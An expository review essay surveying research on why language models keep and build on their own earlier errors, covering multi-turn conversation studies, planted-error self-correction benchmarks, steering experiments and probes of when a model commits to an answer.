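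None of this establishes that earlier errors cause the decline. People usually start a biography with what the subject is famous for and get to the obscure details later, and models trained on their writing presumably do too. If so, later claims would be wrong more often even when the model wrote each one in a separate conversation. That experiment would be easy to run, and it would show how much of the decline self-conditioning might explain.

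### Steering a model away from false claims

Chakrabarti tried to find the cause by intervening while the models wrote. A larger model from the same family computed its own next-token probabilities for the same text. Where it gave a high probability to a token that the smaller model was underrating, a program adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens. The adjustment lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed much more or much less than average, while keeping the average disagreement the same.

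With the best setting for each of six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it fell from 35% to 13%. Settings meant to widen the disagreement didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which is evidence that the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the text. The samples were small, with about 20 answers each for four of the models, and Chakrabarti picked the best settings after seeing the results. Chakrabarti calls the reduction a ceiling because the method needs a stronger model at every step, and anyone who has one could let it write the answer instead.

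The result shows that false claims later in an answer are avoidable, but it is weaker evidence that earlier false claims cause them. The program acted wherever the two models diverged, which could be before or after a false claim, and a better-informed model influenced the choice of words throughout. To isolate the effect of a false claim, an experimenter would have to replace it with a true one and leave everything else unchanged.

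A second version, which adjusted only the tokens between two consecutive false claims, came closer. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model and setting. But the comparison favors the intervention, because Chakrabarti had selected passages in which the second claim was false. The failure rate without the intervention was therefore 100%, and anything that led the model to write a different claim could only improve on it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of the second false claims, but half the claims that follow a false one are true anyway, as the table shows, so drawing a new continuation might have done as well.

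At the first false claim in an answer, the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, and about half of the jump is gone within a single token. Its disagreement with the larger model takes three to five tokens to fall by half. Chakrabarti concludes that a model can no longer detect its risk of being wrong once it has committed to a guess. That fits the theory of self-delusion, but uncertainty about the next token is mostly about wording. In a biography, the comma after a birthplace is just as predictable when the birthplace is wrong, so a model could be sure of the comma while still being unsure of the birthplace.

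### Wrong turns in conversation

In a conversation, a model can write a new answer from scratch each turn, so if it keeps an earlier mistake, the inability to erase tokens can't be the whole explanation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

They split tasks that normally come as a single instruction into several messages. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the facts one message at a time. A model that answers after receiving only the 20 and the 60 will say three hours, which is reasonable given those facts.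 When the user mentions the melting, the model has to drop that answer.

Scores fell by 39% on average compared with the single instruction, and every model did worse on every task. When the same pieces arrived as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. The two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the rest. The models could still do the tasks, and their best runs were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. We would expect this pattern if results depended heavily on what a model happens to write in the first few turns.

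Laban and colleagues found several signs that the models were reusing their early attempts. On coding and math tasks, conversations in which the model first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the turns had an average score of 30.9, compared with 64.4 when the first proposal came in the last fifth. This was despite the early proposals leaving more chances to try again. Solutions also got longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than those the models wrote from a single instruction. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. The models were apparently patching their old solutions when they should have started over.

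The timing result is a correlation, since the researchers didn't control when a model first answered, and some tasks may both invite early answers and be harder. In a more informative experiment, they had the user repeat all the facts in one last message after the split conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6, averaged over four tasks. It scored 90.9 when given the same facts in one message with no earlier conversation. The final message contained all the necessary information both times, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation.

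That conversation contained the user's scattered messages and a lot of extra text, as well as the model's own failed attempts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, rather than a lack of capability. The simulated users may have contributed to such misunderstandings. GPT-4o-mini played the user, and its job was to supply the next fact, so the models mostly had to work out for themselves that an earlier answer no longer held. A person would probably have told them it was wrong. But people also forget details and give up, which is why Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than their simulated ones.

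All 15 models write from left to right, so the study can't show whether writing order causes the problem. It does show that models often build on an old answer when nothing prevents them from writing a new one.

### Newer models and real users

Models newer than those in that study still have the problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested several, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, in conversations where the user adds to a request, revises it or asks for something else. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% relative to the same problem posed in one turn. On software tasks, some models, including GPT-5.1, used up their budget of 100 tool calls without finishing. The early answer in these conversations may have been entirely correct when the model wrote it, so difficulty in abandoning it need not involve defending an error.

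Models' mistakes can accumulate over a programming conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 542 tasks in which the user added a requirement in each of eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. In terms of the two-state chain, the rate of return, $r$, was low. The model gets no signal that an old feature has stopped working unless someone reruns the old tests after each change, so $r$ can be low even in code, where running the program can reveal failures.

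*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar drop on real threads in which patients asked a medical question and then followed up on it. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 two turns later, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. As with Chakrabarti's large models, the stronger model lost more but still finished ahead. The models' earlier answers could have caused the drop, but follow-up questions may simply be harder, since they tend to be about whatever the first answer didn't settle.

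In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model's earlier replies are themselves a problem. They took the math conversations of Laban and colleagues and replaced the model's past replies with a placeholder, but kept the user's messages. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the cases that improved, the model had earlier invented a detail and kept using it, or had carried flawed reasoning from turn to turn until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

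Huang and colleagues also looked at 150 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, write new replies at 729 points in those conversations, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each reply had wrongly carried something over from an earlier one. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), spread over 39% of the conversations. Only 27 of the flagged replies, just under 4% of all 729, repeated a false fact or treated it as true. In the largest group, 39 replies, GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something different. Another 30 reused code that was wrong or no longer suitable.

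The length of a conversation might by itself degrade a model's replies. To test for this, the researchers took the flagged replies in the three largest groups and replaced all the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or from random code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the judge found no carry-over in any of the new replies. That rules out length as the explanation. The result is unsurprising, though, since the unrelated text didn't contain the mistakes that GPT-5.2 could have carried over. Some of the flagged replies might also have shown no carry-over if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

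In one of these reruns, GPT-5.2 told the user that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologized for them, though it hadn't written them. It hadn't written the earlier replies in the rest of the experiment either, since those in WildChat came from older ChatGPT models. So GPT-5.2 repeated mistakes and retracted nonsense that were only labeled as its own. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model sticks to an error because of an internal choice it made before writing it, since GPT-5.2 had made no such choice here. The experiment doesn't show whether the label matters, or whether GPT-5.2 would have relied just as much on the same mistakes in a message from the user.

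The apology also suggests that models are more likely to retract a mistake that is easy to notice. A page of random Wikipedia text in place of an answer is easier to notice than a false detail about a novel, which looks like any other sentence. Consistent with this, *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. GPT-4's rejection of its own false factors fits too, since the follow-up question was about the specific claim that was wrong. If this pattern is general, many of the mistakes that models seem to defend are ones that nothing has prompted them to check.

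## Planted errors: the same mistake attributed to the model or to the user

A model may leave its own mistake uncorrected because it can't recognize the mistake, or because it can and still doesn't correct it. It's hard to tell which when the model made the mistake unprompted, since a model that gets a sum wrong may be bad at sums. Experimenters therefore plant a mistake in the model's answer and let the model continue, then put the same mistake in the user's message instead. If the model corrects the user's version but not its own, it was able to recognize the mistake and didn't use that ability on its own answer. The comparison also bears on whether models treat a mistake differently because it is labeled as their own, a question the WildChat experiment left open.

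### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, built a test of this kind from three sets of problems:

- 286 trivial questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, with an answer that is off by one or names the wrong one of two options.
- 1,313 school math problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each worked solution, and a second model followed the flawed reasoning to confirm that it led to a wrong answer.
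- 448 harder math problems, with solutions in which a language model had made a genuine error.

In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's answer already reads "The answer is 3." The model ends its turn there. When the "3" is in the user's message instead, the model replies that this is incorrect and that the answer is 2.

Tsui counts how often the model ends up with the right answer in each case and defines the blind spot as

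$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A value of 0 means that the model recovers equally often wherever the error is, and 1 means that it never recovers from errors in its own answer. On the school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, recovered from 1.9% of the errors in its own answer and 65.2% of those in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.97. After extra training, the rates were 36.3% and 55.6%, so the blind spot fell to 1 − 0.363/0.556, or 0.35.

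Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows the models' average accuracy. In the last three rows, the error is in the model's answer and Tsui added one word after it.

| Where the error is | Trivial questions | School math | Harder math |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| The user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| The model's answer, then "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
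| The model's answer, then "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| The model's answer, then "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Four open models averaged 62.8% on logic puzzles and problems about tracking shuffled objects, so the effect isn't confined to math.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the underlying gap is small. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 2% of its own errors and 18% of the user's, which gives a blind spot of 0.89. The measure also counts uncorrected errors that the model never tries to rationalize. A model that stops after "The answer is 3." scores the same as one that goes on to invent a proof.

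### "Wait", and what the models trained on

Adding "Wait" after the planted error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. On the trivial questions, the models then did slightly better than when the error was attributed to the user. They evidently could correct these mistakes, but something kept them from starting. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

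Tsui looked for the cause in the training data by counting correction phrases, such as "Wait", "But", "Hold on" and "Hmm". In five common collections of instructions and responses, the typical example contains none, and at least 95% of examples contain no more than one. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. These counts aren't adjusted for length, and reasoning models write much longer texts. "But" and "However" also appear in many sentences that correct nothing. Even so, a model trained only on the first kind of data gets very few examples of an answer being corrected partway through.

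To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model improved on math problems even though more than 98% of the traces weren't about math, so it probably learned a general habit rather than new mathematical knowledge.

The drop in the blind spot slightly overstates the benefit of the training. On school math, the model also got worse at handling the user's errors, from 65.2% to 55.6%, which makes the blind spot look smaller. With the old figure in the denominator, it would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35. A model can also learn more than correction from a reasoning model's traces, which work through a problem at length before the answer. Tsui concludes from a control run that the correction content accounts for a large share of the drop, but some of it may come from the other things the model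 learned.

Reasoning models, which train on far more of this material, had blind spots near zero or below it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 recovered from 91.6% of its own errors on school math and 88.9% of the user's. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B allows an even closer comparison because it can run with its reasoning mode on or off. With the mode off, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own answer, averaged over the three sets. The figure was 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning on.

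### Changing the model's internal state

Tsui also changed the internal activity of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using a method called steering. Tsui first recorded each model's activity at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's answer and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two recordings is a direction in the space of possible internal states. Subtracting some of this difference while the model reads its own error pushes the model towards the state it would be in if the user had made the mistake.

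On school math, the strongest push raised Llama's recovery rate from 2% to 31% and Qwen's from 19% to 61%, closing about half the gap to their rates for the user's errors. A random push of the same size had almost no effect. The direction also worked for Llama on the other two sets, although too strong a push made it less effective on the trivial questions. Under the strongest push, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user. "Wait" barely moved either model along this direction, so it must work through a different mechanism.

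In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) found a similar internal direction behind a different effect of planted answers. Armstrong asked 22 models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding, forced the first answer to be "Yes" or "No", a difference of one token, and measured how the second answer shifted. Removing a single direction from the model's internal activity left at most 17% of the shift in every model. Many of the questions are matters of opinion, and Armstrong didn't compare the model's answers with answers given by a user. But the result shows that an earlier answer can lose most of its influence while staying in the context.

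### What this implies about the writing order

None of these interventions changed the left-to-right order of generation, yet several models went from correcting few planted errors to correcting most of them. Left-to-right generation is therefore not enough to make a model keep an error. The differences among the 14 models before any intervention also support this conclusion. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own answers, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning off, recovered from fewer than 1%.

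Left-to-right generation could still contribute to the blind spot. A left-to-right model needs a word like "Wait" to start correcting an error, and a model that has rarely seen such words has had little practice doing this. A decoder that can overwrite the "3" with a "2" might not need the word. Tsui didn't test such a decoder, so the experiments don't show how much of the blind spot would remain without the left-to-right constraint.

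Limited computation is harder to rule out for the math problems, because adding "Wait" keeps the model from ending its answer and so gives it extra passes through the network as well as a nudge. But the model could have taken those passes anyway, and raising the length limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on the harder problems hardly changed how often models recovered from their own errors. Lack of computation also can't be the explanation on a question like 1 + 1.

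### Whose mistake, or whose turn?

Moving an error from the model's answer to the user's message changes who the mistake is attributed to. It also lets the model start a new reply instead of continuing a text that already looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the benchmark can't separate the effects of these two changes.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) has the model start a new reply in both conditions, after a wrong answer either from the user or from its own earlier turn. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user had suggested the wrong answer and by 37% when the model had apparently given it. The three models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On coding problems, the user's error did somewhat more damage (45% against 36%), even though the model's own mistake appeared five times. But on controversial questions,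 models switched sides more often when the opposite view was in their own earlier turn (28% of replies) than when it was the user's (18%).

These results suggest that much of the blind spot comes from having to continue an unfinished turn, and less from whose mistake it is. But a user who writes "I think the answer is" also puts some pressure on the model to agree (sycophancy), which could make the user's errors look as harmful as the model's own for an unrelated reason.

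Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found that attributing a model's mistake to another source can make the model much more likely to correct it. They put a false step such as 5 × 16 = 96 into a model's reasoning and kept only the problems on which the model failed to correct it. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they first repeated the false step word for word as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. At least one of these attributions significantly raised the rate of explicit correction in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

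Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the researchers ran further versions with Qwen2.5 72B on math. When they repeated the false step inside the model's own reasoning, the correction rate rose by only 7 points. In a separate comparison, putting the step in plain brackets raised the rate from 17% to 33%, wrapping it in a meaningless tag raised it to 40%, and presenting it as a memory entry raised it to 70%. Setting the claim apart therefore accounts for some of the gain, and the label accounts for more. Each figure is based on 30 problems that the researchers selected for failure, so the results show that the label can matter, but not how often it does.

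The two benchmarks also count different things. Tsui counts right answers, while Chen and colleagues count only replies that name the false step and reject it. In their experiment, the relabelling hardly changed how often the final answer was right, because models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how common this is. The experimenters altered one step of a correct chain of thought, cut off the rest and had the model continue. In 45.3% of cases the model reached the right answer without acknowledging the error, in 26.9% it corrected the error openly, and in 27.8% the error led to a wrong answer. Classifying the same continuations with simpler rules raised the last figure to 43.0%, so the shares depend on the method.

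Reaching the right answer without mentioning the mistake differs from all four continuations of a wrong "No" described earlier. The mistake stays on the page, the conclusion contradicts it, and the text doesn't indicate which is correct. A correct final answer doesn't help much if the mistaken step was 5 × 16 = 96 and the reader has already copied the 96 into a spreadsheet.

### Errors the model really made

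A planted error may be one the model would never have made. To check whether the blind spot extends to real mistakes, Tsui collected errors that three small models had left uncorrected in their math and factual answers, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set.

These figures give a lower bound on how often a model had the knowledge to correct its error. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui chose only errors that had gone uncorrected, which makes recovery in the model's own answer zero by design. In the other 90% or so of cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had it and failed to use it under either label. Changing the label seldom led these models to correct their own mistakes, and the 64.5% average shouldn't be read as a rate for ordinary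 use.

GPT-4 did far better in the snowballing experiment, where it rejected 87% of its own false claims. But it was a much stronger model than Tsui's, and each question pointed it to the false claim, while Tsui's models had to find the error in a whole flawed answer.

Planted errors may also be a poor guide to what training achieves. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial mistakes and found that the skill transferred poorly to the models' own mistakes. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated it. Tsui's traces came from reasoning models, not from inserted mistakes, but the 76.0% drop was measured on planted errors and might be smaller on real ones.

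A model can recognize a mistake and still be influenced by it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models and measured performance drops of 10% to 20% on reasoning tasks. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own correct judgment that the attempt was wrong fully prevented this.

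### When mistakes pile up

Most of the experiments so far planted a single mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how a long record of mistakes affects a model. Their task requires no planning or recall of facts from training. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the totals are 88 and 57.

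Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on single turns also declined as the conversation went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake didn't count against every later turn.

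The decline in accuracy could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline had to come from length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is self-conditioning on errors. This experiment is better evidence of self-conditioning than the clustering of false claims in biographies, because the researchers controlled the errors and the later turns were no harder than the earlier ones.

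Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer. Three with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are predicting a likely continuation, and a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another. That fits the idea that an early blunder makes it more probable that the text has a careless author. The models gave only a number, so their answers didn't defend the earlier errors.

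Nam and colleagues saw a similar build-up when the same mistake recurred. Three small models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions after one wrong answer in the conversation, and 24% to 62% after five.

### Why thinking helps and checking doesn't

When Sinha and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, the effect disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The written reasoning didn't refer to those answers, so the models were presumably working out the total from the words.

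The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern in its context. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. Gemma 3 models, which had no such reasoning mode, still made more mistakes after a flawed history, even when the researchers had them reason step by step. In that test the earlier working, including its errors, stayed in the context, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

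Telling models to check themselves worked poorly. In each turn, the researchers asked the model to verify its last total and, if necessary, add up all the numbers again. The Gemma models improved at first, but checking used so many tokens that they ran out of context sooner and then did worse. The Qwen models with reasoning on hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

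Removing old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context contained only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it contained, the better the model did. Some of that gain must come from the shorter text rather than the missing errors. The method also depends on the task. Here the model needs only the last total to continue, but in a legal argument or a large program, the deleted turns might contain something important.

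### A wrong count that never corrects itself

Sinha and colleagues measured how often old mistakes lead to new ones. A follow-up from October 2026, Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether a model ever recovers from an old mistake. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote the number of records so far on each line. Without edits, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then tested the effect of an edit around step 100, changing the count in one of the model's past answers to ten more than the true value.

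In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, each of those later steps would count as correct, because the model added one every time. The model also kept the error partly because the task asked it to carry the previous value forward. When a program stated the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

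Serval also tried a single reminder. In this version, irrelevant text before each record caused the model to miscount without a planted error, and the reminder came once, right after the first mistake. Of the 15 runs with a miscount, 5 never recovered. Another 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again. A reminder before every record prevented all the errors, while neutral text of the same length didn't. That remedy requires a program that already has the correct count, and most uses of a language model have no such program.

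## When the answer is fixed: measurements inside models and in their reasoning

Those experiments don't show how a model arrives at a wrong answer of its own, because the experimenters chose the planted errors. The model may settle on an answer internally before it writes anything, or the choice of one token may determine the answer.

Measurements inside a model can help show whether the tokens it writes cause its commitment, the point after which its eventual answer no longer changes. If the answer is already fixed before the first token, the written tokens didn't cause the commitment. If runs that start from exactly the same internal state end in different answers depending on which token the program drew, the tokens may well have caused it.

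### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues, whose classifiers predicted models' answers before the written reasoning began, used a very simple kind called a difference-of-means probe. They recorded a model's internal activity just before its reasoning on 500 yes/no questions from one task, sorted the recordings by the eventual answer and, as Tsui did for steering, subtracted one average from the other:

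$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

For 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the model's activity pointed along this direction, $w$. They report the probe's success as an AUC, the chance that a random question the model went on to answer "yes" scores higher than a random question it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The table shows the range across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per model and task. In that test, the researchers replaced the written reasoning with either three dots or similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer.

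| Task | Probe's AUC | Answer changed after dots | Answer changed after misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

One question in the anachronism task describes someone speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. On this task, the probe predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, and the answer usually stayed the same when the reasoning was removed. But all five models changed more than half of their correct answers when the text supported the opposite answer. An answer can therefore be predictable before the model writes anything and still not be fixed.

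### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe might detect something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test whether the direction $w$ influences the answer, the researchers added a multiple of $w$ to the model's activity at every token it generated. The share of answers this flipped depended on the model, the task and the size of the multiple. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) summarizes the result by saying that answers flipped in over half of cases.

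That figure needs to be compared with the effect of random pushes, because a strong enough push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which flips half of all yes/no answers. With random pushes of the same size, the share of flipped answers leveled off at around 50%. The probe's direction always flipped more answers than a random one, and the gap was widest in the two largest models, which random pushes affected the least.

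The flipped answers came with two kinds of bad reasoning. In confabulation, the model states a false premise from which the wrong answer follows, as with Messi the basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. GPT-5-mini labelled a random sample of 200 flipped answers, classing 47 as confabulation only, 40 as non-entailment only and 108 as both. Answers with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger. Much of the steered text was therefore too muddled to be a coherent defence of the wrong answer.

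The push also acted on the tokens that state the answer, so it may have caused some flips by changing that last choice directly. We would expect non-entailment in those cases. Confabulation is harder to explain this way, since the false premise appears before the answer, but the push may have corrupted the reasoning, which then produced the answer. Stopping the push just before the answer would help separate these possibilities, but Cox and colleagues leave that to future work.

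The method also failed on the one reasoning model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe predicted its answers well only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped no more answers than a random push did. The researchers suspect that such models work out most of their answers in the written reasoning.

### A wrong answer that thinking barely changed

Jo's own experiment used a single question, in which a user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and made no recommendation in the other 6.

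Half the runs used the model's thinking mode, with up to 4,096 tokens. Nine of the ten correct answers came from that half, but Jo puts the benefit at only about five percentage points. An earlier attempt with a limit of 1,024 tokens had seemed to show a much larger benefit, but 31 of its runs had hit the limit before reaching an answer.

All but ten of the runs sampled their tokens at random. The wording varied but the answer hardly did, so a chance token is unlikely to be the cause. The model may still not have settled on walking before it wrote anything, because every line of reasoning could run into the same misunderstanding. In one run, the model weighed walking speed, weather and effort, briefly considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash, and moved on without asking how the car would get there.

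Jo looked for an earlier commitment with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated prompts. At the very start of the response, it answered "walk" for only 6 of the 16 runs that ended with that recommendation, though the rise between the two points could be due to chance.

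The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six runs in which the model was about to recommend driving. Jo takes this to mean that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overturns it late. It could equally mean that the oracle was picking up something other than the coming answer. The oracle's reliability depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even when the activity it read included the recommendation, the oracle named the right one in only 2 of 16 runs when Jo asked an open question, compared with 11 of 16 when the question offered "walk or drive". Jo calls the internal evidence preliminary, and the study covers one question and one model.

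### Runs that part at the first token

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for prompts on which chance determines whether the model answers correctly. Akarlar ran Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two false completions. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, the model gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, in 3 runs and Yangon in 17.

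Every run of a prompt starts from the same internal state, so only random sampling can explain why some runs ended correctly and others didn't. In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed step by step, the correct and false runs had clearly different next-token distributions after one token. The other two, both arithmetic prompts, took one token longer.

This is close to trivial for the capital of Myanmar, because the first token already begins the name of a city, and a model that has written "Yangon" naturally goes on to describe Yangon. Prompts with a false premise are more informative, and 13 of the 14 forked. After an opening that claims the Amazon flows through Europe, some runs denied it, while others described the river's effect on the regional climate. For these prompts, early wording that stated no answer helped determine whether the model challenged the error or built on it.

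Akarlar then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another. Each patch replaced the activity at the first generated token in one of the network's 28 layers, and the model continued from there. Activity from a false run turned a correct run false in up to 87.5% of trials, while activity from a correct run repaired a false one in at most 33.3%. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that false answers are easy to fall into and hard to leave, which would mean a low rate of return, $r$, in the two-state chain.

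Controls support the modest repair effect. Activity from a correct run of a different prompt repaired 12.5% of false runs, as did activity from another false run of the same prompt. Sampling again without a patch gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. The damage effect had no such controls. They seem to matter because new attempts are usually wrong, so any disturbance that moves the model away from a correct answer would usually produce a false one, whatever the patch contains.

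The 87.5% is also the highest of 28 results, each from 24 trials on 8 prompts. When Akarlar tested the same layer and token in two more experiments, the rate was 58.3% in one and at most 67% in the other. The damage rate still exceeded the repair rate each time, but the headline figures make the gap look more precisely known than it is.

A probe also predicted how often each prompt would go wrong from the model's internal state before the first token, with a correlation of 0.78. Most of this came from telling kinds of prompt apart, since within a kind the predictions were not clearly better than chance. Several prompts about invented things, such as a Treaty of Borgovia, led to fabrication in all 20 runs. So in this small model, the internal state set the odds of an error, and on prompts that could go either way, the first few tokens decided the outcome.

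### Wrong answers with the right one still available

A token can settle the answer even when no token is chosen at random. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied short answers to trivia questions, using a program that always picked the most probable token. In one case the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral. Tokens that begin one of its names had a combined probability of 0.50, but this was split between "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13), "St" (0.12) and others. The program instead picked "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most probable single token at 0.31.

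The researchers tested nine instruction-tuned models from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, the model had assigned a probability of at least 0.2 to a token that could begin the correct answer, and this share rose with model size.

This overstates how often the model could have produced the right answer. In about four-fifths of these cases, the wrong answer began with the same token as the right one, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" and the answer was Adam Smith. The probability on "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. Cases in which the model started with a different token, like "Mos", made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

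In those stricter cases, training made a clear difference. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest to 0.57 in the largest. In the versions without instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.3 at every size. The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the rest, so the trend doesn't reflect size alone, but the Llama models showed the same contrast. All of these models write from left to right, so how much probability they give a wrong first token depends on their training. In the cathedral case, a program that added up the probabilities of the different spellings would have chosen the right answer.

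### How much reasoning follows the commitment

A reasoning model can commit to an answer at any point in the text before it. To find that point, researchers cut the reasoning off at many places, prompt the model to answer immediately and record its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence with three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters. The model's confidence usually jumped within a single sentence. In Google's Gemma 4, the jump typically came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, depending on the task, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

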